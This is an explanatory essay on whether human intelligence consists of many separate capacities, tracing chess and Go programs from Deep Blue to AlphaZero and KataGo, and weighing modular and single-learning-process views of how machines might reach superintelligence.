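# Is human intelligence many capacities that chess programs lack, and must machines have them all before superintelligence?

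## How chess programs work and what their success was taken to show

Chess programs have been beating world champions since 1997, but they can only play chess. They cannot follow a story or find their way around a kitchen, which most people can do without any special talent. One explanation is that human intelligence consists of many capacities, meaning things a mind can do, by whatever mechanism, such as remembering, planning or inferring what others believe. On this view, these capacities also include common sense, reasoning about the world and perhaps consciousness, each of which requires its own complex computation, and playing chess uses very little of that computation.

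Some researchers instead think that one learning process could produce all these capacities, and others think that human intelligence is more specialised than it looks. The dispute affects what we should expect of machines. If intelligence consists of many capacities that must each be achieved separately, a machine may need all of them before it can surpass people overall.

A "chess-style system" is any program that reaches superhuman skill in one game with fixed rules, by search, learning or both, and does nothing else. Deep Blue is the best-known example. A language model that plays chess as one task among thousands is not a chess-style system.

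### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM built to play chess, used a basic method that was almost half a century old when it played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Shannon described the parts in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950): a tree of possible moves, a function that scores positions, and a rule for working back from the scores to choose a move.

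The tree starts from the position on the board. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players can see everything that has happened, and once play begins, it involves no chance. In principle, a machine could therefore follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards to perfect play. Shannon calculated that this is impossible in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

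A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's illustrative version gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for every legal move available, and then subtracts the opponent's total. He warned that such scores mean little in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for only one move, so the program has to keep looking ahead until the position is quiet.

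Minimax is the rule that turns the scores into a choice. It rests on the assumption that the opponent will pick whichever reply is worst for the program, so that a move is worth only as much as its worst reply. Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the resulting positions, from the program's side, like this:

| Move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Minimum |
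|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The program chooses move A because it has the highest minimum: max(min(3, 12), min(2, 8), min(14, 1)) = max(3, 2, 1) = 3. Move C leads to the best position in the table, but a competent opponent will never allow it. In a deeper search, the program repeats this step level by level back to the current position, taking the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves.

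Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. After finding that A is worth 3, the program turns to B and finds that the first reply yields 2. B can then be worth at most 2, so the program drops it without scoring the other reply, which is worth 8. It has to score both replies to C, because the first yields 14 and only the second, which yields 1, rules C out. If it had examined C's replies in the opposite order, it would have skipped the 14 too, so programmers work to have likely good moves examined first. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, most programs for two-player games combine minimax with alpha-beta pruning.

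The savings grow quickly with depth. Four moves by each side, with 30 choices at every turn, lead to 30⁸ final positions, or about 656 billion. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta has to score only about 1.6 million of them. (No real program orders its moves perfectly, so actual savings are smaller.)

IBM's team added speed and a great deal of human chess knowledge to this scheme. With 480 custom chips, Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second in 1997; Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at 2 a second. At Deep Blue's speed, scoring all 656 billion positions in the example above would take about 55 minutes, and scoring the 1.6 million would take about a hundredth of a second. The machine usually looked six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more in some lines. David Levy and Monty Newborn, both veterans of computer chess, estimated that each extra half-move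 of depth adds 50 to 70 points on the Elo scale, which measures players' strength, so faster hardware led fairly directly to better play. The evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, which the team tuned using thousands of master games, and grandmasters supplied a library of openings.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. By the rematch in May 1997, Deep Blue was about twice as fast, and it won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. Raw speed soon mattered less. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while evaluating only 8 million positions a second, because it was more selective about which lines of play it searched.

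### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, kept the combination of search and evaluation but discarded the human chess knowledge. It grew out of work on the board game Go, which Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface dated April 2020. Programmers trained on minimax had learned to make sure that a program tried every move, since a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead sampled the tree, deliberately skipping some moves, and it worked much better in Go. DeepMind then combined it with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers, to make AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1, when specialists had thought such play was at least ten years away.

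AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. One is an estimate of the likely result, which does the job of Deep Blue's evaluation function. The other is a probability for each legal move, which steers the search towards moves worth examining. The search grows a tree one position at a time by walking down from the current position again and again, at each point taking the move with the highest value of

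Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate for the positions already reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term gives a high score to a promising move with few visits. As the move's visits increase, the term shrinks and the score depends mostly on Q. At the end of each walk, the network evaluates one new position, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program in match play makes the move with the most visits.

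The network gets its skill from self-play. It starts with random numbers, so its first games are close to random. Training shifts its estimates towards the results of those games, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network learns from somewhat stronger play than its own. DeepMind ran the same procedure separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which makes it more general than anything in Deep Blue, though the program trained on chess still plays only chess.

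Much else stayed as it was in 1997. AlphaZero was given the rules from the start and depended on them, since a program can search ahead only if it can compute exactly what each move leads to. Nothing on the board is hidden. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so the program's result is always clear. A program can also lose millions of practice games and use up nothing but computing time. Someone learning to run a hospital ward has hardly any of these advantages. Full information is probably the least necessary of them, because self-play also brought breakthroughs in poker and the war game StarCraft, as Plaat notes, and players in both games hide things from each other.

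### What people expected of a chess champion

Before 1997, many researchers treated chess as a test of intelligence itself. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon argued in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was reasonable at the time. A program can't search every possible line of play, and people play well while considering only a few moves, so a strong program would apparently need whatever lets people ignore the rest. According to the Computer History Museum, their own early chess program, NSS, used rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it explored.

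In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought programs that strong would have general intelligence and temperaments, so one might turn down a game out of boredom and suggest talking about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to step outside a system and survey it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a single subject. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that in 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player.

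Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged Hofstadter's guess thoroughly disproved even before the rematch, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He pointed out how little Deep Blue knew about chess. It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever stand on a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. Yet Davis also thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and playing to that weakness. Deep Blue's win in the 1997 rematch weakened that evidence, a possibility Davis had allowed for. His broader point was that a reasoner who can abstract is vastly more adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but it is a claim about breadth, which a chess match cannot test.

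Deep Blue refuted the claim that world-beating chess requires general intelligence. Its victory also undercut Newell, Shaw and Simon's inference that a successful chess machine would reveal the core of the human intellect, since IBM had built such a machine and it had not done so. Hofstadter remarked in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his later complaint that Deep Blue's play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

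People may still use general capacities when they play chess. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a proposal for a conference session on computer chess, cites psychological studies which indicate that human players reason quite differently from chess programs, and in ways that also help them with many other kinds of problem. On this reading, Hofstadter's mistake was to assume that the human way of playing chess was the only one. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a passage reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* that playing chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others".

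Good moves are also weak evidence of any other ability. In the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue made an odd move that unsettled Kasparov, who suspected either human interference or something like human ingenuity. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move and picked one at random, as Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports.

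In 1950 Shannon predicted that skilful machine chess would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow their concept of thinking. Hofstadter responded by narrowing the concept. Newborn argued that programs like Deep Blue do think when they play, according to Stanford University's announcement of a symposium in October 1997. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, called such programs "a little bit" intelligent.

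### General intelligence, superintelligence and three separate claims

Deep Blue's narrowness matters more here than whether it thinks, and judging how narrow it is requires a definition of general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, including new ones. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel defines it similarly, as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Distillations concludes from his definition that bacteria and text-correcting software are intelligent, since they also complete goals. Requiring a wide range of goals and situations, including new ones, rules out that conclusion, or at least makes general intelligence a matter of degree. By this standard Deep Blue has almost no general intelligence, however well it plays chess.

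Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in how much they require. Distillations describes it as a program that could learn to complete any task, and gives the imagined example of Deep Blue's programmers asking it to identify a face in a photograph after it beat Kasparov. A claim that AGI has arrived, or is decades away, means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

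The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue was superhuman only at chess, so it was far from superintelligent. Because the definition requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains, an intellect could be worse than people in a few and still qualify.

The explanation of chess programs' narrowness with which this section began tends to arrive as a package, along with a forecast about superintelligence. It contains three claims:

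- Composition: human general intelligence consists of many capacities, each resting on complex computation of its own.
- Gap: machines lack some of the capacities that people have.
- Necessity: a machine must have all of those capacities before it can be superintelligent.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, if human intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities but engineers have already reproduced them all, then composition is true and there is no gap. Necessity may also be false, if a machine with half of those capacities could have outdone people in virtually all domains by other means, as Deep Blue did in chess.

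If a single learning process produces everything people can do, composition is false. The gap claim would still be true of a machine with a weaker version of that process, or with too little experience of the physical world, because it would be unable to do some things that people do. Even then, necessity could be false, because the missing capacities might lie in the few domains where a superintelligence does not need to perform well, or the machine might get the same results in some other way.

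The claim that machines must have every human capacity before they can be superintelligent could be true even if one process produced all those capacities and machines already had them. Those machines would meet the requirement, but whether they were superintelligent would depend on something else, such as how well they used each capacity.

A list of things that machines cannot do, however long, does not establish that superintelligence requires any of them. Bostrom, for one, expects machine minds to have strengths and weaknesses very unlike those of people. Chess is a limited precedent for his view. A machine reached the top of a single domain without the capacities that people bring to it, but the rules of that domain were known, the score was clear and practice took almost no resources.

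## The view that human intelligence is made of many complex capacities

The case that human intelligence is made of many capacities begins with the fact that Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. In 1997, people often confused this limitation with a different complaint, that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched through millions of move sequences without understanding any of them. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) separates the two, accepting the criticism that Deep Blue could only play chess but rejecting the argument about search.

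McDermott rejected the first because any explanation of intelligence has to end in steps that are not themselves intelligent. A theory that explains how people understand chess positions by pointing to a part of the mind that understands them explains nothing. A brain presumably works because billions of neurons each carry out hundreds of tiny, unintelligent operations a second. An intelligent computer would therefore look as blind as Deep Blue to anyone who watched its individual steps.

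People find this hard to accept because they can't observe their own steps. McDermott imagined a grandmaster who plays well mostly by comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right position simply occurs to the grandmaster, and we call that insight. If we watched a computer laboriously check the positions by the same method, we would call it mindless. McDermott doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue did, but he thought they could not establish this by introspection. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Hofstadter's comparison with flying without flapping wings. He argued that aeroplanes really do fly, so Deep Blue really did think about chess.

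However, Deep Blue could only play chess. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott saw breadth as the essence of intelligence, so he credited Deep Blue with only a little intelligence.

Breadth alone does not show that intelligence consists of many capacities, since a single general capacity could also produce it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder traces the argument from narrowness back to Descartes, who proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine built to imitate one: whether it could hold a conversation, and whether it could do many different things tolerably well. Descartes expected machines to fail because he thought they would need a separate mechanism for each skill, whereas people have reason, a general capacity he called a "universal instrument".

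Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, instead explained it by many kinds of intelligence. He thought the most important division was between formal intelligence, which works in closed and well-defined systems such as chess, and common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what will matter. He cites Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that nobody could fully write down the know-how behind common sense for a computer. Deep Blue had a great deal of formal intelligence but could not do the weekly shopping, which most people can do even though they are poor at chess. This is only weak evidence for two separate capacities, since many people who play chess badly have hardly practised it. Stronger support has to come from a theory of what the parts are, or from cases where one capacity is missing and another is intact.

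### Minsky's society of mind and Moravec's paradox

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, proposed that the mind is made of unintelligent parts, which he called agents. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent named Builder starts the tower, has blocks added to it and determines when to stop. To add a block, Builder relies on another agent, which uses others to find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Those depend on further agents for seeing and for moving the hand. No agent can build a tower alone, since even Builder does little more than switch on other agents, but together they can. Agents can also conflict, as when hunger or the pleasure of knocking things down stops the building.

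Minsky's theory goes further than McDermott's argument. Anyone who thinks the mind is a mechanism can agree that it consists of unintelligent parts, but Minsky also held that the parts are of many different kinds and that no single principle explains how they add up to intelligence. A neural network with billions of nearly identical units is consistent with McDermott's argument, but fits Minsky's theory only if training organises those units into a variety of different mechanisms. *The Society of Mind* contains little experimental evidence that the human mind has this variety, and is valuable mainly for showing how such a mind could work.

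The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect everyday capacities to need more computation than chess. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has refined these abilities until we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. A chess program therefore has a fairly easy target, because it only has to beat a species with no special talent for chess, while a household robot has to match abilities that evolution has highly refined.

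The explanation is only partly convincing. An ability's age is a poor guide to its complexity, since natural selection could take a very long time to find something simple. The explanation also suggests that machines should master the oldest abilities last. Vision is far older than language, yet by 2016 neural networks were close to human accuracy on some tests of object recognition but still well behind people at understanding language, as Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) noted in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. This was probably partly because researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train on. Still, Moravec was right that we can learn little about the computation behind a task from how much effort it takes people.

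### Five ingredients of human learning

Lake and colleagues drew on research in cognitive science to list what machines were missing. They proposed a set of core ingredients of human learning and thought, and argued that the neural networks of the time lacked most of them or had only limited versions. One of their test cases was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, while catching fish and avoiding birds and bears. Five of the ingredients, and the help each could give to someone new to the game, are as follows:

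| Ingredient | What it is | Use in Frostbite |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | Expecting objects to persist, stay solid and move along smooth paths | Seeing the birds and floes as objects with predictable movements |
| Intuitive psychology | Understanding behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs | Inferring that birds are dangerous because an expert avoids them |
| Causal models | Explaining what one sees by what produced it | Working out that landing on a white floe adds a block to the igloo |
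| Compositionality | Building new ideas from familiar parts | Coping with a level that has a new mix of fish, birds and floes |
| Learning to learn | Using earlier learning to speed up later learning | Drawing on experience of other games and tasks |

The first two appear very early. Infants expect objects to behave in these ways by two months, and at around three months they begin to distinguish neutral characters from those who hinder others.

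Intuitive psychology shows why an ability that feels simple may need complex computation. Suppose one person walks towards a box and a second person blocks the way. The second seems to be hindering the first. If the box contains something harmful and the first person doesn't know it, the second is protecting them. If the first person knows and wants it anyway, the second is being paternalistic. A program that relied on visual cues would need another rule for each variation, and the rules would soon become unmanageable. Someone who can reason about goals and beliefs can handle all the variations.

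Intuitive physics raises a similar problem. Facebook researchers trained a neural network called PhysNet to judge whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall, and it outperformed people on synthetic images. It needed 100,000 to 200,000 example scenes to learn this one judgement. People can also predict what would happen if someone bumped the table or glued two of the blocks together, with no further training.

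The Frostbite comparison used DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen images and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them but did badly on Frostbite, where a player has to plan several steps ahead. DQN played each game for about 924 hours, almost 500 times the two hours a professional games tester had, yet its Frostbite score was less than 10% of the professional's. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% after similar amounts of play, but one of them was below 3.5% after two hours, close to the score for random moves. Two of the paper's authors also tried the game, and both beat the professional's average score after watching about two minutes of expert play and practising for 15 to 20 minutes.

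Two players in an informal trial are too few to measure learning speeds exactly, though the gap was so large that precision hardly matters. A more serious objection is that the comparison was unfair, because adults bring years of experience to a new game and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and a machine that learns like a person needs something equivalent to what people already know. They also listed new goals that a person could adopt at once but that DQN would have needed retraining for, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little.

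The gap between how much practice programs and people need later narrowed. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched or beat the human benchmark on about half of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which is close to one of the paper's recommendations, but nobody had built intuitive physics or psychology into it.

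Lake and colleagues provide good support for one part of the composition claim, that people draw on many capacities even in a simple game. They provide much less support for the idea that each capacity has its own machinery, since they took no position on whether the capacities are innate or learned. They also didn't argue that machines must have all these capacities before superintelligence. Their paper is about machines that learn and think like people, and they said it had little relevance to AI research that doesn't try to imitate human thought.

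### Losing language and keeping reason

Brain injuries offer more direct evidence of separate capacities, because a person can lose one and keep another. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. The men struggled with sentences whose meaning depends on word order but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of the steps changes the answer.

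Brain imaging also suggests that language is separate from some other mental capacities. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located the language regions in each volunteer's brain by comparing activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. Most of those regions responded little or not at all when the same people did arithmetic, held information in memory or listened to music. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to a set of frontal and parietal regions, which are active in many kinds of demanding task, predicted worse performance on tests of solving new problems, while damage to the language regions did not.

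These findings are strong evidence that language and reasoning depend on largely different systems in the adult brain. They do not show that a child could develop one without the other, since Varley's patients had used language for decades before their injuries. They also give little support to dividing reasoning into many small capacities, because the same frontal and parietal regions are active in many different tasks. A similar doubt arises because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a factor called *g*.

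### The attack on superhuman Go programs

A program can play Go far better than any person and still not understand everything an amateur understands. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave a simple example in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

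The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, and learned only from its own side of the games. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A rule against early passing stopped it. The next attacker exploited a deeper weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

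More search helped KataGo, but not enough. Each "visit" in the table is one walk down the search tree:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but the attacker loses to amateurs.

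People could copy the attack. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players later used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

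KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat them all:

- The first defence was KataGo's own practice on ring positions. The original attacker never beat the defended program, but retraining raised its win rate from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on the same strategy.
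- The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 visits per move.
- For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, called a vision transformer. Ring attacks still worked, which ruled out the original type of network as the cause.

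Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose the mistake.

The failed defences are better evidence than the defeats that KataGo lacks a concept people have. The defeats alone do not prove it, because a program trained on endless games against a fixed copy of a human expert might find strange weaknesses in people too, and nobody has trained one. To a person, the different ring attacks are minor variations on one idea, and it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against them. KataGo practised on many examples and still did not learn the general idea. Superhuman play therefore doesn't guarantee that a program has even an amateur's simple concepts.

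However, this result complicates the claim that superintelligence requires every human capacity. KataGo was far stronger than any person at ordinary Go without understanding rings, and this gap mattered only once an opponent set out to exploit it. Anyone who argues that superintelligence requires a particular human capacity has to say whether a machine needs it to outperform people in general, or to have no weakness that people could exploit.

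### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Other superhuman programs contain a good deal of what human players know. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. They chose concepts that a computer could calculate directly, such as whether a player is in check or still has both bishops. They then tried to predict the value of each concept in a given position from a weighted sum of the activity inside the network. If the prediction is accurate on new positions, the network must contain information about the concept in an accessible form.

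Many of the predictions were accurate. Predictions from an untrained network were poor, and many began to improve rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, so the network had acquired the information through self-play. This method shows that the information is in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses a concept when it picks a move. The match with human ideas was also imperfect. For instance, the standard count of the pieces' value became harder to recover from the network's later layers as training went on.

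In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people did not already have. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had rejected. They looked for patterns of network activity that were stronger all along the chosen line, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

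They then kept only the candidates that were both teachable and new. A candidate counted as teachable if an earlier version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It counted as new if it fitted the network's activity on AlphaZero's games better than the network's activity on games between grandmasters.

Four leading players tried to learn the surviving concepts. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues recorded in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

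| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that in one line AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

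Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Some of the gain may have come from learning to expect surprising moves, and the study had no group that practised on unrelated positions to test this. If the result holds up, AlphaZero's advantage comes partly from ideas that people can understand and learn, as well as from computing power.

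AlphaZero and KataGo learn in similar ways, so self-play can produce a rich set of human-like concepts and still miss an easy one. Researchers can't tell which concepts a program has from its results, so they have to look inside it or attack it to find out. AlphaZero's concepts are also all about chess, so McDermott's complaint about narrowness still stands.

### Whether the standard keeps moving

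Critics of the many-capacities view suspect that its defenders will always find something else that machines lack. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as evidence of intelligence. This habit is known as the AI effect, and a popular saying defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the usual example, because many people dismissed Deep Blue's victory as mere calculation.

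McDermott's distinction answers part of this. People who dismissed Deep Blue because its search was blind gave a reason that would deny intelligence to any mechanism, including the brain. But those who dismissed it as narrow were applying a standard that Descartes had set in 1637. It was also reasonable to think less of chess as a test once Deep Blue had won without general intelligence.

The complaint is stronger against lists of missing capacities. If defenders of the view add a new item whenever machines acquire an old one, no machine could prove them wrong. They can avoid this by saying in advance which capacities they mean and what would count as having them. Lake and colleagues did some of this in 2016 with their alternative goals for Frostbite, which anyone can still set a program. Van Gelder's 1997 guess that machine common sense might take centuries is at least a forecast that could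 turn out to be wrong.

### Whether engineers must build each capacity separately

Even if the brain uses separate systems for language, reasoning and physics, engineers may not have to build them separately. A single process, natural selection, produced all of the brain's systems. AlphaZero's training procedure contained nothing specific to bishops or king safety, yet the network acquired information about both. A single learning process with enough varied experience might produce intuitive physics and psychology in the same way, whether or not the result divides into parts like the brain's.

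Defenders of the many-capacities view have two replies. The first is that AlphaZero learned all its concepts from a single game with fixed rules and a clear result, and that capacities for the everyday world may be much harder to learn. Lake and colleagues allowed that a network might approximate an infant's social reasoning after a tremendous amount of training, but they doubted that training on prediction alone would give it genuine concepts of agents and goals, which it would need to cope when the situation changed. The second reply is that learning can leave gaps that more of the same training doesn't fill, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows.

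Both replies give reason to doubt that every capacity will develop automatically, but they don't show that each one must be designed separately. A gap left by one kind of training might close with broader experience or a better learning method. Evidence about brains can't settle whether separate designs are needed, because that depends on what a learning process can produce in a machine.

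## The view that one learning process can produce the capacities

Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, thinks the history of AI shows how much a learning process can do. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of research. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which improves the programs at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from someone who uses a more general method with far more computation.

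Chess is his first example. Most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though self-play helped as well as search. In speech recognition, programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a competition in the 1970s. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but later abandoned them for neural networks that learn from examples.

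Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computing, human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. But far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Search and learning can use the extra computing, while handwritten knowledge tends to make it harder for a program to do so.

Minds can still be complex on this view. Sutton calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and gives this as a reason not to design them by hand. He argues that space, objects and other agents are complicated because the world is, and that nobody will ever finish describing it, so engineers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. Minsky and Sutton could agree that a finished mind contains many different mechanisms and disagree only about how to make one.

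The history supports Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggests. Deep Blue relied heavily on human chess knowledge, so AlphaZero would have been a better example. Vision networks also rely on a human idea, convolution, which makes a network look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The record supports building in less human knowledge than researchers wanted to, but not leaving it out entirely. Each of his winning programs also did only one job. A general method that produces a good chess program and a separate, good speech recogniser has not yet produced a single system with both abilities.

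### Many abilities from one reward

In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed that a single system could acquire most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence by pursuing one goal in a rich enough world.

They describe an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action that may depend on everything it has observed and done so far, and gets a reward R, which is a single number. Its goal is to make the total

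R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

as large as possible, or a version of the total in which later rewards count for less. The environment is everything outside the part that makes decisions, including other people and the agent's own body.

Suppose the agent is a squirrel's brain and its reward is the absence of hunger. To keep earning that reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead other squirrels that might steal from them. It isn't rewarded directly for memory or deception. Silver and colleagues think that almost any reward would have similar effects. An agent that earned one point for each round pebble might begin by learning to recognise pebbles, and eventually study the tides, invent machinery and found a company to collect more of them.

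Under this proposal, a range of abilities is supposed to arise from a reward that isn't specific to any of them. The proposal would be trivial if each ability had its own reward, because a designer can produce any particular behaviour by rewarding it directly. AlphaZero is the best evidence for the proposal. Its reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Go researchers had previously treated openings, local tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own method, and had great trouble combining the results. AlphaZero avoided this problem by learning them all together. Anyone who plans to build human capacities one at a time will also have to combine them, on a much larger scale.

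This view combines two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that an agent that maximised its reward in a world like ours would have the abilities needed to succeed there. That is close to true by definition, since if animals that can't spot predators get eaten, a very successful animal can probably spot predators. The second is that a learning agent could reach this level in practice. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and give no guarantee about how much experience it would take. They also accept that some knowledge has to come before learning. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so evolution must supply that knowledge, as a designer might for a machine.

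TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its defenders repeatedly assert it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism seems fair for the part of the hypothesis that is nearly a definition. The conjecture about learning has more substance because it could be false, since agents might never acquire the abilities however long they trained.

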